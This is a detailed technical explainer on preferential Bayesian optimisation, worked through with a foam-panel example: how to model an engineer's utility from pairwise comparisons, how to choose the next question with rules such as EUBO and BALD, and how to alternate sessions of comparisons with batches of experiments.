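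The system can also keep the lopsided distribution. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga proved in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) that under the probit model the exact distribution is a *skew Gaussian process*, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows for asymmetry. The system still can't calculate the mean directly, but it can draw random utility functions from the exact distribution and average them. Simple sampling methods slow down exponentially as answers accumulate, because they reject almost every draw. Benavoli and colleagues used a sampler that rejects none. In their tests, searches based on the exact distribution found good designs sooner and took less computing time than searches based on Laplace's approximation.

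For the foam team, accuracy should matter more than speed here. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the amount of data, which is a serious problem with 100,000 film ratings but a trivial one with 80 comparisons. The team therefore gains little from the main benefit of variational methods, which is that they scale to large datasets.

### What comparisons cannot settle

The probit model depends only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to the utility of every panel changes none of its predictions. Multiplying every utility and *λ* by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point or the unit of utility, however many there are. Software has to fix both by convention. Wu and Gardner, for example, set the average utility to zero and the noise to 1 before fitting.

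If the engineer never made a mistake, her answers would determine even less about her utility function. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* explains, any transformation of the function that keeps the outcomes in the same order would fit her choices equally well. Her inconsistency lets the model estimate the relative sizes of the gaps in utility. If she picks B over A almost every time but B over C only 60% of the time, the model infers that B beats A by the larger margin. That inference is reliable only to the extent that her errors depend on utility in the way the model assumes.

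The team therefore can't set a target such as "stop at a utility of 8". It also can't compare Tuesday's utilities with Monday's if the software has changed the scale in between, as the method in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does at every iteration. A gap in utility becomes meaningful when the team converts it into a change in a property, such as weight. If 1 kg of extra weight lowers utility by 50 units, a gap of 2 units is equivalent to 40 grams.

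The missing scale can also worsen a fit. Wang and colleagues estimated the two weights of a utility in which the second property counts twice as much as the first, using a standard Bayesian method that initially assumed the weights were independent. After 20 error-free comparisons, the average estimates had the right ratio, but the ratio varied between random draws because the correlation between the weights was only 0.75. The correlation would be 1 if only the scale were uncertain, and reaching 0.95 took about 100 comparisons.

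### Linear weights and Chebyshev scalarization

The system also has to assume something about the shape of *g*. The simplest assumption is a weighted sum, with the weights estimated from the engineer's choices instead of supplied by her. With two properties, the system only has to learn the rate of exchange between them. But the earlier example of panels A, B and C showed that her choices may not fit any single rate, whether that rate is estimated or supplied.

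The problem is worse where the Pareto front bends inwards, which engineers call a concave part of the front. Suppose the team scores stiffness and lightness from 0 to 10, so that more is better for both, and has three panels:

| Panel | Stiffness score | Lightness score |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 1 |
| H | 5 | 5 |
| J | 1 | 10 |

All three are on the front, and an engineer who wants a balanced panel would choose H. Let *w* be the weight on stiffness and 1 − *w* the weight on lightness. H always scores 5. G scores 1 + 9*w*, which is below 5 only if *w* is less than 0.44. J scores 10 − 9*w*, which is below 5 only if *w* is more than 0.56. No weight satisfies both conditions, so H never has the highest score. This is because G and J average 5.5 on both properties, which is better than H, and under any weighted sum at least one of two panels scores at least as high as their average. The system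 would therefore never recommend H, however many questions it asked.

*Chebyshev scalarization* avoids this by scoring a design mainly on its weakest property. Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

*s*(*y*; *θ*) = min over *j* of (*θⱼyⱼ*) + *ρ* × (sum over *j* of *θⱼyⱼ*).

The *θⱼ* are weights that add up to 1, and *ρ* is a small positive number that gives some credit for the other properties. With equal weights and *ρ* = 0.05, H scores 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, while G and J each score 0.5 + 0.275 = 0.775. If *ρ* is small enough, every design on the front is best for some choice of weights.

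Many algorithms use this formula only to search. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), for example, draws new weights at random each time it picks a controller, to explore different parts of the front. Ozaki and colleagues, who proposed the improvement requests described earlier, instead treat the weights as the expert's own and estimate them from the answers. This needs few answers, but it assumes that the worst property dominates, which is wrong for an engineer who would accept a heavy panel if it were stiff enough.

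### Gaussian processes and monotone neural networks

A Gaussian process assumes only that similar outcomes have similar utilities. It can therefore represent a balanced preference, a change of slope at 30 N/mm, or lower utility for a panel that is too stiff, but it needs more answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial gives an example with only one property, room temperature, and a simulated person who has three favourite temperatures, depending on the activity. After 19 error-free comparisons among whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25°C, the model's prediction of whether the person preferred 20°C to 18°C was still uncertain. After 40, the prediction was nearly certain, although the comparisons had never included that pair.

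A Gaussian process also doesn't know that lighter is better. Between two panels the engineer has judged, it may predict that utility falls as weight falls, and the team may spend an experiment finding out that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues build that knowledge in. Their model is an ensemble of eight small neural networks, all trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. An exponential function makes every weight in the networks positive, so raising any property should never lower the predicted utility. (The guarantee isn't quite strict, because the networks pass their signals through a function called Swish, which falls slightly over part of its range.)

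Training applies a penalty to each comparison:

max(0, 1 − *α*(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂))*p*),

where *p* is +1 if the expert chose *y*₁ and −1 if she chose *y*₂, and *α* is a positive number that the training adjusts. The penalty is zero once the preferred outcome leads by a sufficient margin. The spread between the eight networks serves as the measure of uncertainty, after the software has put their outputs on a common scale.

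The researchers tested the ensemble on six simulated problems with 2 to 10 settings and 2 to 9 properties, and repeated each test 20 times. Each run started with 16 or 32 experiments and 10 or 20 comparisons, then alternated between one experiment and one comparison. The simulated experts made errors, mostly on close pairs. Among the methods that learned a utility from outcomes, the ensemble came closest to the best possible design on every problem except the one whose true utility was linear, where a linear model did slightly better. On the other five it beat the linear model, and it beat the Gaussian process throughout. In a separate illustration, the ensemble picked up a utility curve with two peaks after 15 comparisons, while the Gaussian process needed 30. (The peaks lay along a line where one property rose as the other fell, so the underlying utility could still increase in both.)

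In an *ablation study*, which removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes, performance dropped without the monotone constraint and also with a single network instead of eight. But the ensemble beat the Gaussian process even without the constraint, so the assumption that more is better explains only part of its advantage. Wang and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's poor uncertainty estimates mainly to the missing scale of utility, and found that it still predicted well which option would win a comparison.

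Some features of the tests favoured the ensemble. The system could ask only about outcomes it had already measured, which put the Gaussian process at a disadvantage. Removing that limit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The paper also assumes that more of each property is never worse, so it offers no evidence about materials that can be too stiff. For those materials, a model forced to make utility rise with stiffness would be wrong, and further answers could not correct it. Three of the six problems were also fairly easy because the best design was in a corner of the range, where Bayesian optimization tends to sample anyway.

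### When one utility is not enough

Suppose the engineer prefers panel B for walls and panel C for floors, and the questions don't mention the use. If she thinks of walls half the time and floors the other half, she will choose each panel about equally often. A model with a single utility function will assign B and C equal utility and treat her answers as noisy. More questions will only reduce its uncertainty about this estimate, and it may recommend a compromise that suits neither use.

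Astudillo and colleagues handle such cases by giving each objective its own hidden utility function. The expert sees a few designs and names the best one for each objective. In one example, the user of a robotic exoskeleton judges comfort while a technician cares about energy use. The system fits a Gaussian process with a logistic model of choice to each set of answers. To pick the next designs, it draws random Chebyshev weights and random utility functions that fit the answers so far, then shows the designs that would be best under those draws. The method estimates the Pareto front between the hidden utilities, from which the people involved can choose.

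The method gave the best overall results on six simulated problems, including exoskeleton walking and autonomous driving. It consistently did better than a standard preferential method that received one inconsistent overall answer to each question. A slightly modified version provably identifies every design on the front eventually if the number of designs is finite, but the proof doesn't show how quickly. Each extra objective also adds another answer to every question. If the engineer can state the intended use, it takes less effort to include it in the question and fit separate utilities for walls and floors.

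### Choosing a model with 20 to 80 answers

By a rough count, 20 answers are too few to estimate the exchange rates among eight properties precisely. Suppose the team knows only that one exchange rate, *c*, is between 0 and 100. With perfect answers and ideally chosen pairs, each comparison halves the range, so five would narrow it to a width of about 3. Eight properties have seven exchange rates, so the same precision would take about 35 answers, and more in practice, because real answers contain errors. Even a linear model could therefore use up half the budget. The most effective way to reduce the number of questions may be to leave out properties that hardly vary among the feasible panels.

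Beyond that, the choice depends on what the team already knows about the engineer's preferences.

| What the team knows | Sensible first model |
|---|---|
| The remaining panels are so similar that exchange rates hardly change | Linear weights |
| The weakest property largely decides | Chebyshev scalarization |
| More of each property is never worse, but the shape is unknown | Monotone neural-network ensemble |
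| Some property has a best value in the middle | Gaussian process |
| The answer depends on the use or the person | A separate utility for each |

For the foam panel, the monotone ensemble is probably the best starting point, as long as the engineer confirms that extra stiffness never makes a panel worse. Her one-sentence answer may be more useful to the system than a dozen comparisons. If she says a panel can be too stiff, the team should use a Gaussian process and plan for closer to 80 answers than 20.

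Fitting a second model to the same answers takes no more of the engineer's time. If a linear model and the ensemble recommend the same panel, the choice of model doesn't matter much yet. If they differ, the two panels are worth asking her to compare.

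## Choosing the pair to show next

Once the system has a model of the engineer's utility, it can use that model to choose her next question. If it showed her random pairs instead, most of her answers would be of little use. Suppose the foam team has 100 candidate panels, of which ten are good. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 81% contain no good panels and fewer than 1% contain two. In a session of 40 random questions, the engineer would spend about 32 comparing panels that aren't good. The system would still learn something about good panels from those answers, but it would learn more by asking about good panels directly.

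A question can also be useless because the answer is obvious. If the model already gives panel B a 99% chance of beating a panel that sags under its own weight, her answer will almost certainly change nothing.

### How much better will the final choice be?

Lin and colleagues derive a rule for choosing pairs from the effect of one more answer on the final choice. If the team stopped asking now, it would recommend the outcome with the highest expected utility. Another answer would shift the estimates, and a different outcome might come out on top. The value of showing her *y*₁ and *y*₂ is the expected rise in that highest figure:

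*V*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = E[max over *y* of E(*g*(*y*) | all answers, including the new one)] − max over *y* of E(*g*(*y*) | answers so far).

This is the value of information of a question, and researchers call a rule that maximises it a *knowledge gradient*. It is slow to compute because, for every pair it considers, the system has to update the utility model for each of the two possible answers and search for the new best outcome each time.

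If the engineer never makes a mistake, a much simpler score leads to an equally good question. The *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO, is

EUBO(*y*₁, *y*₂) = E[max(*g*(*y*₁), *g*(*y*₂))],

which is the utility the team expects from whichever of the two she prefers.

The proof compares EUBO with the first term of *V*, since the second term is the same for every pair. After any answer, the team could simply recommend the panel she picked, which would give an expected utility equal to EUBO. The best available recommendation is at least as good, so the first term of *V* is never below EUBO. Now take any pair, and note which outcome the team would recommend after each of her two possible answers. If the system showed her those two outcomes instead, she would pick the better one, so their EUBO is at least as high as the first term of *V* for the original pair. No pair can therefore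 beat the one with the highest EUBO. This is the first theorem of Lin and colleagues: when answers contain no errors, any pair that maximises EUBO also maximises *V*. (It assumes that the set of possible outcomes is closed and bounded, and that the model's means and covariances are continuous.)

Their second theorem covers an expert whose answers follow the probit model with noise *λ*. The pair with the highest EUBO then has a value of at least

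(the best value possible with error-free answers) − *Cλ*, where *C* = *e*^(−1/2)/√2 ≈ 0.43.

With *λ* at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the loss is at most 0.21 units of utility. It is small because she rarely makes a mistake when the gap between the two utilities is wide, and a mistake loses little utility when the gap is narrow. The theorem's constant is also conservative. The expected loss from following her answer peaks when the two utilities differ by about 1.06*λ*, where she picks the worse option 23% of the time and the average loss is only 0.24*λ*.

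Both theorems assume each question is the last. The best single question isn't necessarily the best first question in a session of 40, and neither theorem gives a bound on how much the team might lose by looking only one step ahead.

### Three pairs, two rules

EUBO is quick to compute because the usual approximations give the utilities a normal distribution. If the two expected utilities are *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the utilities, then

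EUBO = *μ*₁Φ(*d*) + *μ*₂Φ(−*d*) + *s*φ(*d*), with *d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/*s*.

The first two terms average the expected utilities, weighted by each option's chance of being the better one. The last term adds credit for uncertainty about which is better. Suppose the system is considering three pairs, and no panel has an expected utility above 1.0:

| Pair | Expected utilities | *s* | EUBO | Information gain (bits) |
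|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| Q | 1.0 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R | 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

For pair Q, *d* is 0.4, so EUBO is 1.0 × 0.655 + 0.6 × 0.345 + 1.0 × 0.368 = 1.23. The team can expect 1.0 without asking, so asking adds 0.23. Both panels in pair P are good, but asking about them adds only 0.04 because they are so similar that choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

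Pair R is the most uncertain of the three, but the expert's answer would not change the recommendation. If the two panels are equally uncertain, the expected utility of the winner rises from 0 to 0.60, which is still below the 1.0 of the panel the team would already recommend.

The last column comes from a different rule, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, call Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the whole utility function the most. The score is

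*h*(average of *p*) − average of *h*(*p*), with *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Here *p* is the probability that she picks *y*₁ under one plausible utility function, and both averages are over all such functions. The score is high when *p* is close to 0 or 1 under each function but averages close to 0.5 because the functions disagree.

The second term stops the rule from wasting questions on pairs that are merely hard to tell apart. The prediction for pair P is also close to 50:50, but nearly every plausible function gives that prediction because the two panels are so alike. A rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would keep selecting such pairs. BALD gives P a score of 0.03 bits and selects R, which scores 0.56.

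The right rule depends on what the team will do with the answers. If it's about to choose a panel from the present range, EUBO's choice of Q is right. Houlsby and colleagues recommend information gain when the later decision is unknown or the model has to serve several purposes. If the foam team expects a new resin next year to change which panels are possible, the engineer's answer about R could provide useful information about their taste. The rules also conflict less when the utility function has only a few weights, because an answer about two poor panels can then narrow down the same weights that decide between good ones. The method of Ozaki and colleagues has such a utility function and uses BALD to choose comparisons and improvement requests.

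### Comparing only outcomes that a design can produce

Both rules search a set of possible outcomes that the team has to define. The simplest set is a box, such as every stiffness from 20 to 40 N/mm combined with every weight from 0.9 to 1.4 kg. But EUBO favours outcomes with high expected utility, so it would steer the questions towards the stiffest, lightest corner of the box, even if no recipe can produce that combination.

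Lin and colleagues limit the search to outcomes that a design could plausibly produce. Before each question, the system draws one outcome function at random from the surrogate model. This function is a guess at the stiffness and weight of every possible recipe, consistent with the tests so far. The system treats the guess as true, finds the pair of recipes whose outcomes have the highest EUBO, and shows the engineer those outcomes.

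If the tests so far leave open whether any recipe can reach 35 N/mm at 1.1 kg, some draws will include such a panel and others won't, so only some of the questions will be about that trade-off. As experiments accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the questions concentrate on panels the team can make.

Lin and colleagues also derived a close variant, which shifts the predictions for all recipes by the same random number of standard deviations. It approximates the ideal question for a team that will run one more experiment before choosing. Computing that question exactly would take several minutes each time. In Lin and colleagues' pilot studies at Meta, data scientists answered comparisons in 8 to 13 seconds on average, so waiting minutes between questions would be impractical.

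The researchers tested the rules in a single session of questions after one batch of experiments. The system measured 16 designs if the problem had up to five settings, and 32 otherwise. The first few comparisons used random pairs of those designs, and each rule chose the pairs after that. After every five answers, they recorded the true utility of the design that the system would have recommended. They ran each test 100 times, with simulated experts who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

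On all the test problems, both versions of EUBO that used plausible outcomes did at least as well as the alternatives throughout the session. BALD with the same restriction was slightly behind. When EUBO drew outcomes from a simple box, it asked too many questions about outcomes that no design could achieve, and its utility model became steadily worse at identifying the best design. The box was also unrealistically good, because the researchers had fitted it around 100 million samples of the true outcome function, while a real team would have to guess the limits.

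EUBO's lead was largest on a problem in which breaking any of six constraints reduced the utility almost to zero. Lin and colleagues suggest that comparing two nearly worthless outcomes may improve the overall shape of the utility model but does little to locate its peak. EUBO rejects pair R for the same reason. The results also suggest that EUBO tolerates a kind of error its theory doesn't cover, since these simulated experts were as likely to be wrong about an easy pair as about a close one.

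### Earlier rules, and questions with more than two options

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends EUBO to settings where the expert compares designs directly, without a separate model of outcomes, and to questions with any number of options, *q*. The score is the expected utility of the best of the *q* options.

Most earlier rules for this setting have been called heuristic because nobody had derived them from the value of a comparison. One rule takes the design with the highest expected utility among those already shown and pairs it with the design that has the highest expected improvement over it. Others come unchanged from ordinary Bayesian optimization, where each test returns a number rather than a comparison. These often work well early on, but the mismatch can become serious later.

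Batch expected improvement, which applies the expected-improvement score to a set of designs, is an example. In ordinary optimization, it rightly discourages testing the current favourite again. But when the expert is comparing designs, showing the favourite next to a challenger is the main way to find out whether the challenger is better. If the foam team has used panel B for years and knows its utility well, expected improvement would tend to leave B out and compare new panels with each other. The team would then learn which new panel is best but not whether it is better than B.

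Astudillo and colleagues proved that this can go on forever. In one example, the expected regret under batch expected improvement never falls below a fixed positive amount, however many questions the system asks. Under qEUBO, the expected regret shrinks to zero faster than 1/*n* after *n* questions, though they proved this only for pairs, with a finite number of designs and under some technical conditions.

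In simulations with 150 two-option questions after a random start, qEUBO beat the other rules on every problem except the design of a car cab, which was one of six. Two of the six problems used data from people, one on their preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and the other on which computer animation they thought looked more like fire. In principle, the strongest rival was a rule that picks questions to learn where the best design is, instead of to learn the whole utility function. It did clearly worse than qEUBO and took 13 to 25 seconds to choose each question, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO. The system can hide such delays by computing the next question for each possible answer while the expert is still thinking.

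Showing four options instead of two reduced regret faster per question. Going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. These tests didn't measure time, so they don't show whether four options are worth the extra reading. The guarantee against errors also weakens as options are added. Under the logistic model, the maximum loss is 0.28 times the noise scale for two options and 0.60 times for four.

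*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) uses the same score to choose the final menu of designs to offer the expert. Choosing a menu of two is the same calculation as choosing a question, so each pair the expert sees is also the pair the system would offer if it had to stop there. In the paper's simulations, longer menus helped most when the expert had answered few questions or made many errors.

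### Allowing for wrong answers

EUBO is calculated as though the engineer's answer will be correct. Suppose that *λ* is 0.5 and that the two panels in each pair are equally uncertain. If the engineer picks the weaker panel in pair P, its expected utility rises from 0.90 to 0.92, and the other panel's falls from 1.00 to 0.98. The team would still recommend the other panel, so the question is worth nothing, although its value under EUBO is 0.04. Allowing for wrong answers reduces the value of asking about pair Q from 0.23 to 0.16.

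Q wins either way, so EUBO's optimism does no harm here. It causes a problem late in a search, when most promising pairs look like P. Wu and Gardner found that EUBO then tends to choose two almost identical designs close to the estimated best one. Both designs have high expected utility, so the pair's EUBO is high, but an expert who makes errors can hardly tell them apart.

Their exact knowledge gradient avoids this by including the errors in the calculation. It applies their formula for updating the mean, described earlier, to both possible answers:

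P(*y*₁ wins) × max over *y* of E(*g*(*y*) | *y*₁ wins) + P(*y*₂ wins) × max over *y* of E(*g*(*y*) | *y*₂ wins).

The system searches for four points at once: the two options to show and the best recommendation after each of the two possible answers. It then shows the options and discards the recommendations. In a two-dimensional example, this rule placed the options on either side of the estimated best design, far enough apart for the answer to show which way utility was rising.

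Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six test functions with two to seven settings, asking 100 questions after a random start and averaging over 20 runs. The simulated expert got either 10% or 30% of comparisons wrong among the top 1% of designs, depending on the noise level. The knowledge gradient beat EUBO and the other rules on all but one function at the lower noise level, and beat nearly all of them at the higher level. A version of expected improvement that doesn't account for the nature of comparisons was also surprisingly competitive, so the choice between sensible rules may matter less over 100 questions than the theory suggests.

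EUBO can still do better when the answers are reliable. With an error-free expert on the two-dimensional Levy function, a standard test problem with many peaks, it finished 0.0182 below the optimum, against 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. This tiny gap arose because the knowledge gradient assumed more noise than there was and chose overly cautious questions. It therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the expert's consistency.

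EUBO restricted to plausible outcomes is the safer starting point for the foam team, because Lin and colleagues tested it with separate models of outcomes and utility. Wu and Gardner modelled utility directly as a function of the design in their tests. Their formula would work just as well with outcomes, and switching to it would make sense if the system starts showing the engineer pairs she can't tell apart.

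### Pairs that have nothing in common

EUBO usually picks two new options for every question. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive KappaSharp* that this leaves the comparisons disconnected. If the engineer compares K with L and then M with N, her answers reveal something about the gap within each pair but nothing directly about whether K is better than M. Only the model's assumption that similar options have similar utilities links the two pairs.

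They prove that, as questions accumulate, her answers inform at most about half of the independent directions in which the utilities could vary. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because new pairs lower the fraction by adding options, not by reducing the number of differences she compares. Twenty questions about new pairs involve 40 options, and twenty questions that each add one new option to an old one involve 21, but both sets compare 20 differences in utility.

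The disconnection can still make the fitted model unstable. Shao and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the utility estimates towards their starting values, most strongly where the initial assumptions are weakest. The penalty applies only when the model's confidence about recent comparisons is high, and it doesn't change the rule for choosing pairs. On 11 test problems with 5 to 20 settings, it improved results by up to 10.9% over standard preferential Bayesian optimization. This disconnection should be milder for the foam panel. Its utility depends on only two properties, so most panels the engineer sees will resemble others she has judged.

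A large number of settings also makes it harder to find good pairs. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* reports that rules such as EUBO, which search the whole range, become inefficient as settings are added. Searching near the current best design worked better on complex problems with many settings and steep peaks, while searching the whole range remained competitive on smoother, smaller ones.

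### Evidence on keeping to feasible designs

When a reliable simulator can predict outcomes quickly, the system can calculate what each design would produce and compare only those outcomes, without drawing plausible outcome functions. Huber and colleagues tested this approach with qEUBO on four simulated problems with three to nine properties, allowing 50 questions after a random start. They also tried mapping the Pareto front first, then asking only about designs on it.

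Choosing pairs from the whole range of designs worked better than starting from a ready-made front on every problem except the one with three properties. Starting from the front gave quick early gains, but progress stalled because the front was too coarse to include the best designs. All the versions chose questions with qEUBO, so the study tests where to look for pairs, not how to score them. The search was slower but still worked when simulated experts made errors on 15% or 30% of comparisons between top designs.

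A study with human participants found a larger benefit from ruling out impossible designs. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) started with a wheel model that had nine settings and 2,450,000 possible combinations. The researchers removed wheels with faulty geometry, such as spokes that stuck out beyond the rim, and wheels that failed a simplified structural simulation. This left 30,502 combinations, about one in 80. They then trained a neural network on the remaining wheels to describe each one with five numbers instead of nine.

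Forty people used both versions to look for target wheels, choosing the closest match from four suggestions over 20 rounds. With the screened, five-number version, they got closer to the target on average, and more of the suggestions were feasible. The best final match was closer for eight of the ten targets. People also chose slightly faster, averaging 5.5 seconds instead of 5.8.

The experiment changed both the screening and the number of settings, but the same researchers ran simulations that separated the two effects. Reducing nine settings to five without screening made the search worse than keeping all nine, so the screening was essential. The system scored its suggestions with a rule other than EUBO, and participants could see the wheel they were looking for. The study therefore supports removing infeasible designs before asking questions, but it doesn't test which rule best uncovers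 a tacit preference.

Some failures only show up when somebody makes the design. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets the user report failed robot trials as well as compare trials. The system then adds artificial comparisons that rank every failed trial below every successful one, and uses EUBO to choose the next pair. This method reduced failures by 63% on simulated problems. The foam engineer could likewise report a panel that crumbles in her hands, and the system would then ask less often about similar recipes. Crumbling is not one of the measured properties, so the system would have to link the failure to the recipe rather than to the panel's stiffness and weight.

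## Alternating rounds of questions and experiments

Good questions help the foam team learn what the engineer wants, but only an experiment can produce a better panel, so the team needs a schedule that covers both. Lin and colleagues proposed alternating batches of experiments with sessions of *preference exploration*, in which the expert compares pairs of outcomes while no experiments are running.

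### The procedure

1. **Run the first experiments.** The laboratory makes a batch of panels, with recipes spread evenly over the whole range, and measures their stiffness and weight.
2. **Fit the outcome model.** A Gaussian process learns to predict the outcome of any recipe from the measurements so far.
3. **Hold a session of comparisons.** The engineer compares pairs of outcomes, which the system chooses with a rule such as EUBO.
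4. **Fit the utility model.** The system estimates her utility function from all her answers, including those from earlier sessions. (It also updates this model during the session, to choose each new question.)
5. **Choose and run a batch of experiments.** A score based on both models picks the next recipes.
6. **Repeat steps 2 to 5** until the budget runs out.
7. **Let the expert choose.** The engineer looks at the measured results of every panel and picks the one she likes best.

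The schedule suits work in which questions take minutes and experiments take days. Lin and colleagues estimated from pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta that 75 comparisons would take about 15 minutes. In the kind of online experiments these employees run, the first batch typically has three to five designs per setting, and later batches have about half as many. By that rule, a foam recipe with ten settings would need 30 to 50 panels before the first session, and those panels could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

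The rounds can also be very small. Wang and colleagues alternated single experiments with single comparisons. *Comparative Explanations* (2025), which adds an explanation to each pair, used 20 initial designs and 32 comparisons spread over several sessions.

### Choosing experiments while the utility is uncertain

In step 5, the system is unsure what each recipe would produce and also how much the engineer would like the result. Lin and colleagues use a score that averages over both kinds of uncertainty. They call it qNEIUU, for noisy expected improvement under utility uncertainty, where *q* is the number of designs in the batch:

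qNEIUU(*x*₁, …, *x*_q) = E[max(0, best new utility − best old utility)].

The best new utility is the highest value of *g*(*f*(*x*)) in the proposed batch, and the best old utility is the highest among the designs already tested. If the team knew the utility function exactly and tested one design at a time, this would be ordinary expected improvement.

Suppose three utility functions fit the engineer's answers equally well, and the best panel so far scores 0.5 under each. The team can make one more panel and has two candidates, S and T, whose outcomes it can predict exactly.

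| | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Utility 3 | Mean utility | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best panel so far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | – |
| Design S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Design T | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Design S is slightly better than the existing panel whichever function is right. Design T is better by 0.6 under the first function but worse under the other two. Because shortfalls count as zero in the score, T's expected improvement is 0.6/3 = 0.20, twice that of S, even though T's mean utility is lower.

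Counting a shortfall as zero makes sense if the engineer can go back to the old panel when she dislikes T. Astudillo and Frazier, who introduced the score for single experiments, derived it by assuming that the expert picks her favourite from all the tested designs at the end. If she does, testing T gives her an expected utility of (1.1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for S.

If the team had to recommend a panel without learning more about the engineer's preferences, S would be better than T. Recommending T would give its mean of 0.57, which is below the 0.60 the team could get from S. So T is better only if the team knows her utility better by the time of the final choice.

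That knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. One comparison between T and the old panel would be enough to show whether the first function is right, because the engineer would prefer T only under that function. If she answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, testing T is worth 0.67. S would become the better experiment only if her answers were wrong more than 30% of the time. A team that plans to use this score should therefore keep some of her time for the end.

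The system scores a batch by counting only its best design under each function, so a near-copy of T would add almost nothing. Adding S to T raises the score from 0.20 to 0.27. Adding a design U, which scores 1.1 under the second function and 0.3 under the others, raises it to 0.40, because the batch then contains an excellent panel under two of the three functions that might describe her preferences.

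In a real problem, there are infinitely many plausible outcome and utility functions, so the system samples them. Lin and colleagues' software draws 32 sets of possible outcomes and 8 utility functions, then averages the improvement over all 256 combinations. For each combination, it also recalculates the highest utility among the tested designs, because measurement errors and uncertain preferences leave some doubt about which of them is best. Wang and colleagues use their eight neural networks as the utility functions, rescaled so that none dominates the average.

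### How well the full loop works in simulation

Lin and colleagues tested the complete procedure with three sessions of 25 comparisons. Their main tests used four problems and three kinds of simulated expert.

| Problem | Settings | Properties | What the simulated expert wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | Good results on every property, since one bad result spoils the whole |
| DTLZ2, a synthetic test function | 8 | 4 | An outcome close to a particular target |
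| OSY, a synthetic problem with constraints | 6 | 8 | Every property above a threshold, with little credit for more |
| Car cab design | 7 | 9 | The same, with different thresholds |

(The main text of the paper gives DTLZ2 four settings and eight properties, but the function is defined only when there are more settings than properties.)

The researchers ran a first batch of 16 or 32 designs, then three more batches of 8 designs each for vehicle safety and 16 each for the other tests. They ran every test 30 times and recorded the true utility of the best design tested so far.

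On all four problems, the loop with EUBO questions came closest to the benchmark that used the true utility. Two of the problems, OSY and car cab design, have more properties than settings. The other methods compared were preferential Bayesian optimization and qNParEGO, a Pareto method that spreads its search by drawing random Chebyshev weights.

The version of preferential Bayesian optimization in these tests had the same number of questions and experiments, but it could ask only about designs already tested. It usually chose its questions by Thompson sampling, which draws random utility functions that fit the expert's answers and shows the expert the designs that score best under them. Replacing Thompson sampling with a version of EUBO hardly changed the results, so the rule for choosing questions was evidently not the cause of the method's weaker results.

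The ranking also held when the simulated experts made most of their mistakes on close pairs. The researchers set the noise level so that the experts would be wrong 10% of the time on random pairs of good designs. Because each method chose different pairs, the actual error rate ranged from 3% to 20%. It was often higher for the EUBO methods, but they still did at least as well as every other method.

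Measuring success by the best design tested makes the final choice look easier than it is. It assumes that the expert finds that design without effort or error, although the same simulated expert got one comparison in ten wrong. Picking the best of 80 designs by comparing them in pairs would take 79 comparisons, which is more than the whole budget for questions. Lin and colleagues suggest ranking the designs by the learned utility first, so that the engineer can concentrate on a shortlist. But if the utility model is wrong, the best design may be far down the ranking.

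Later researchers have replaced parts of the loop without changing its structure. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) reran the six problems that Wang and colleagues used, modelling the utility with a Gaussian process that assumes more of each property is never worse. This model did better than the ordinary Gaussian process and often matched the neural-network ensemble. A better utility model can therefore improve the search with the same schedule of questions and experiments.

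### One long session or several short ones

Each of the three sessions interrupts the engineer, and the laboratory may have to wait for her. Lin and colleagues therefore tried asking all 75 questions after the first batch, then running the other three batches without her. For the methods that model outcomes and utility separately, the difference in final results between one session and three was not statistically significant. The EUBO methods averaged slightly higher with several sessions, but 30 runs might not be enough to tell whether such a small gain was real.

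An early session relies on less accurate predictions, but it makes up for this by giving the system 75 answers instead of 25 when it chooses the second batch, and 75 instead of 50 when it chooses the third. The system stores each answer with the figures the engineer saw, so it can apply the same answers to the better predictions that follow each new batch.

Rules that aim to learn the whole utility function, such as BALD, did best with all the questions at the start. Asking early helped most when the questions came from a fixed box of outcomes. Experiments don't change that box, so waiting would not have improved the questions, and asking early made the answers available for every later batch.

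Preferential Bayesian optimization did much worse with a single session, and its progress almost stopped after the second batch. The method ignores measured outcomes, so it learns from an experiment only when the expert compares the new design with another. After the single session it received no more comparisons, so it had to choose the third and fourth batches from the same data as the second. That session also covered only the designs in the first batch, which were spread over the range and mostly mediocre. With repeated sessions, the system could ask about better designs as it found them.

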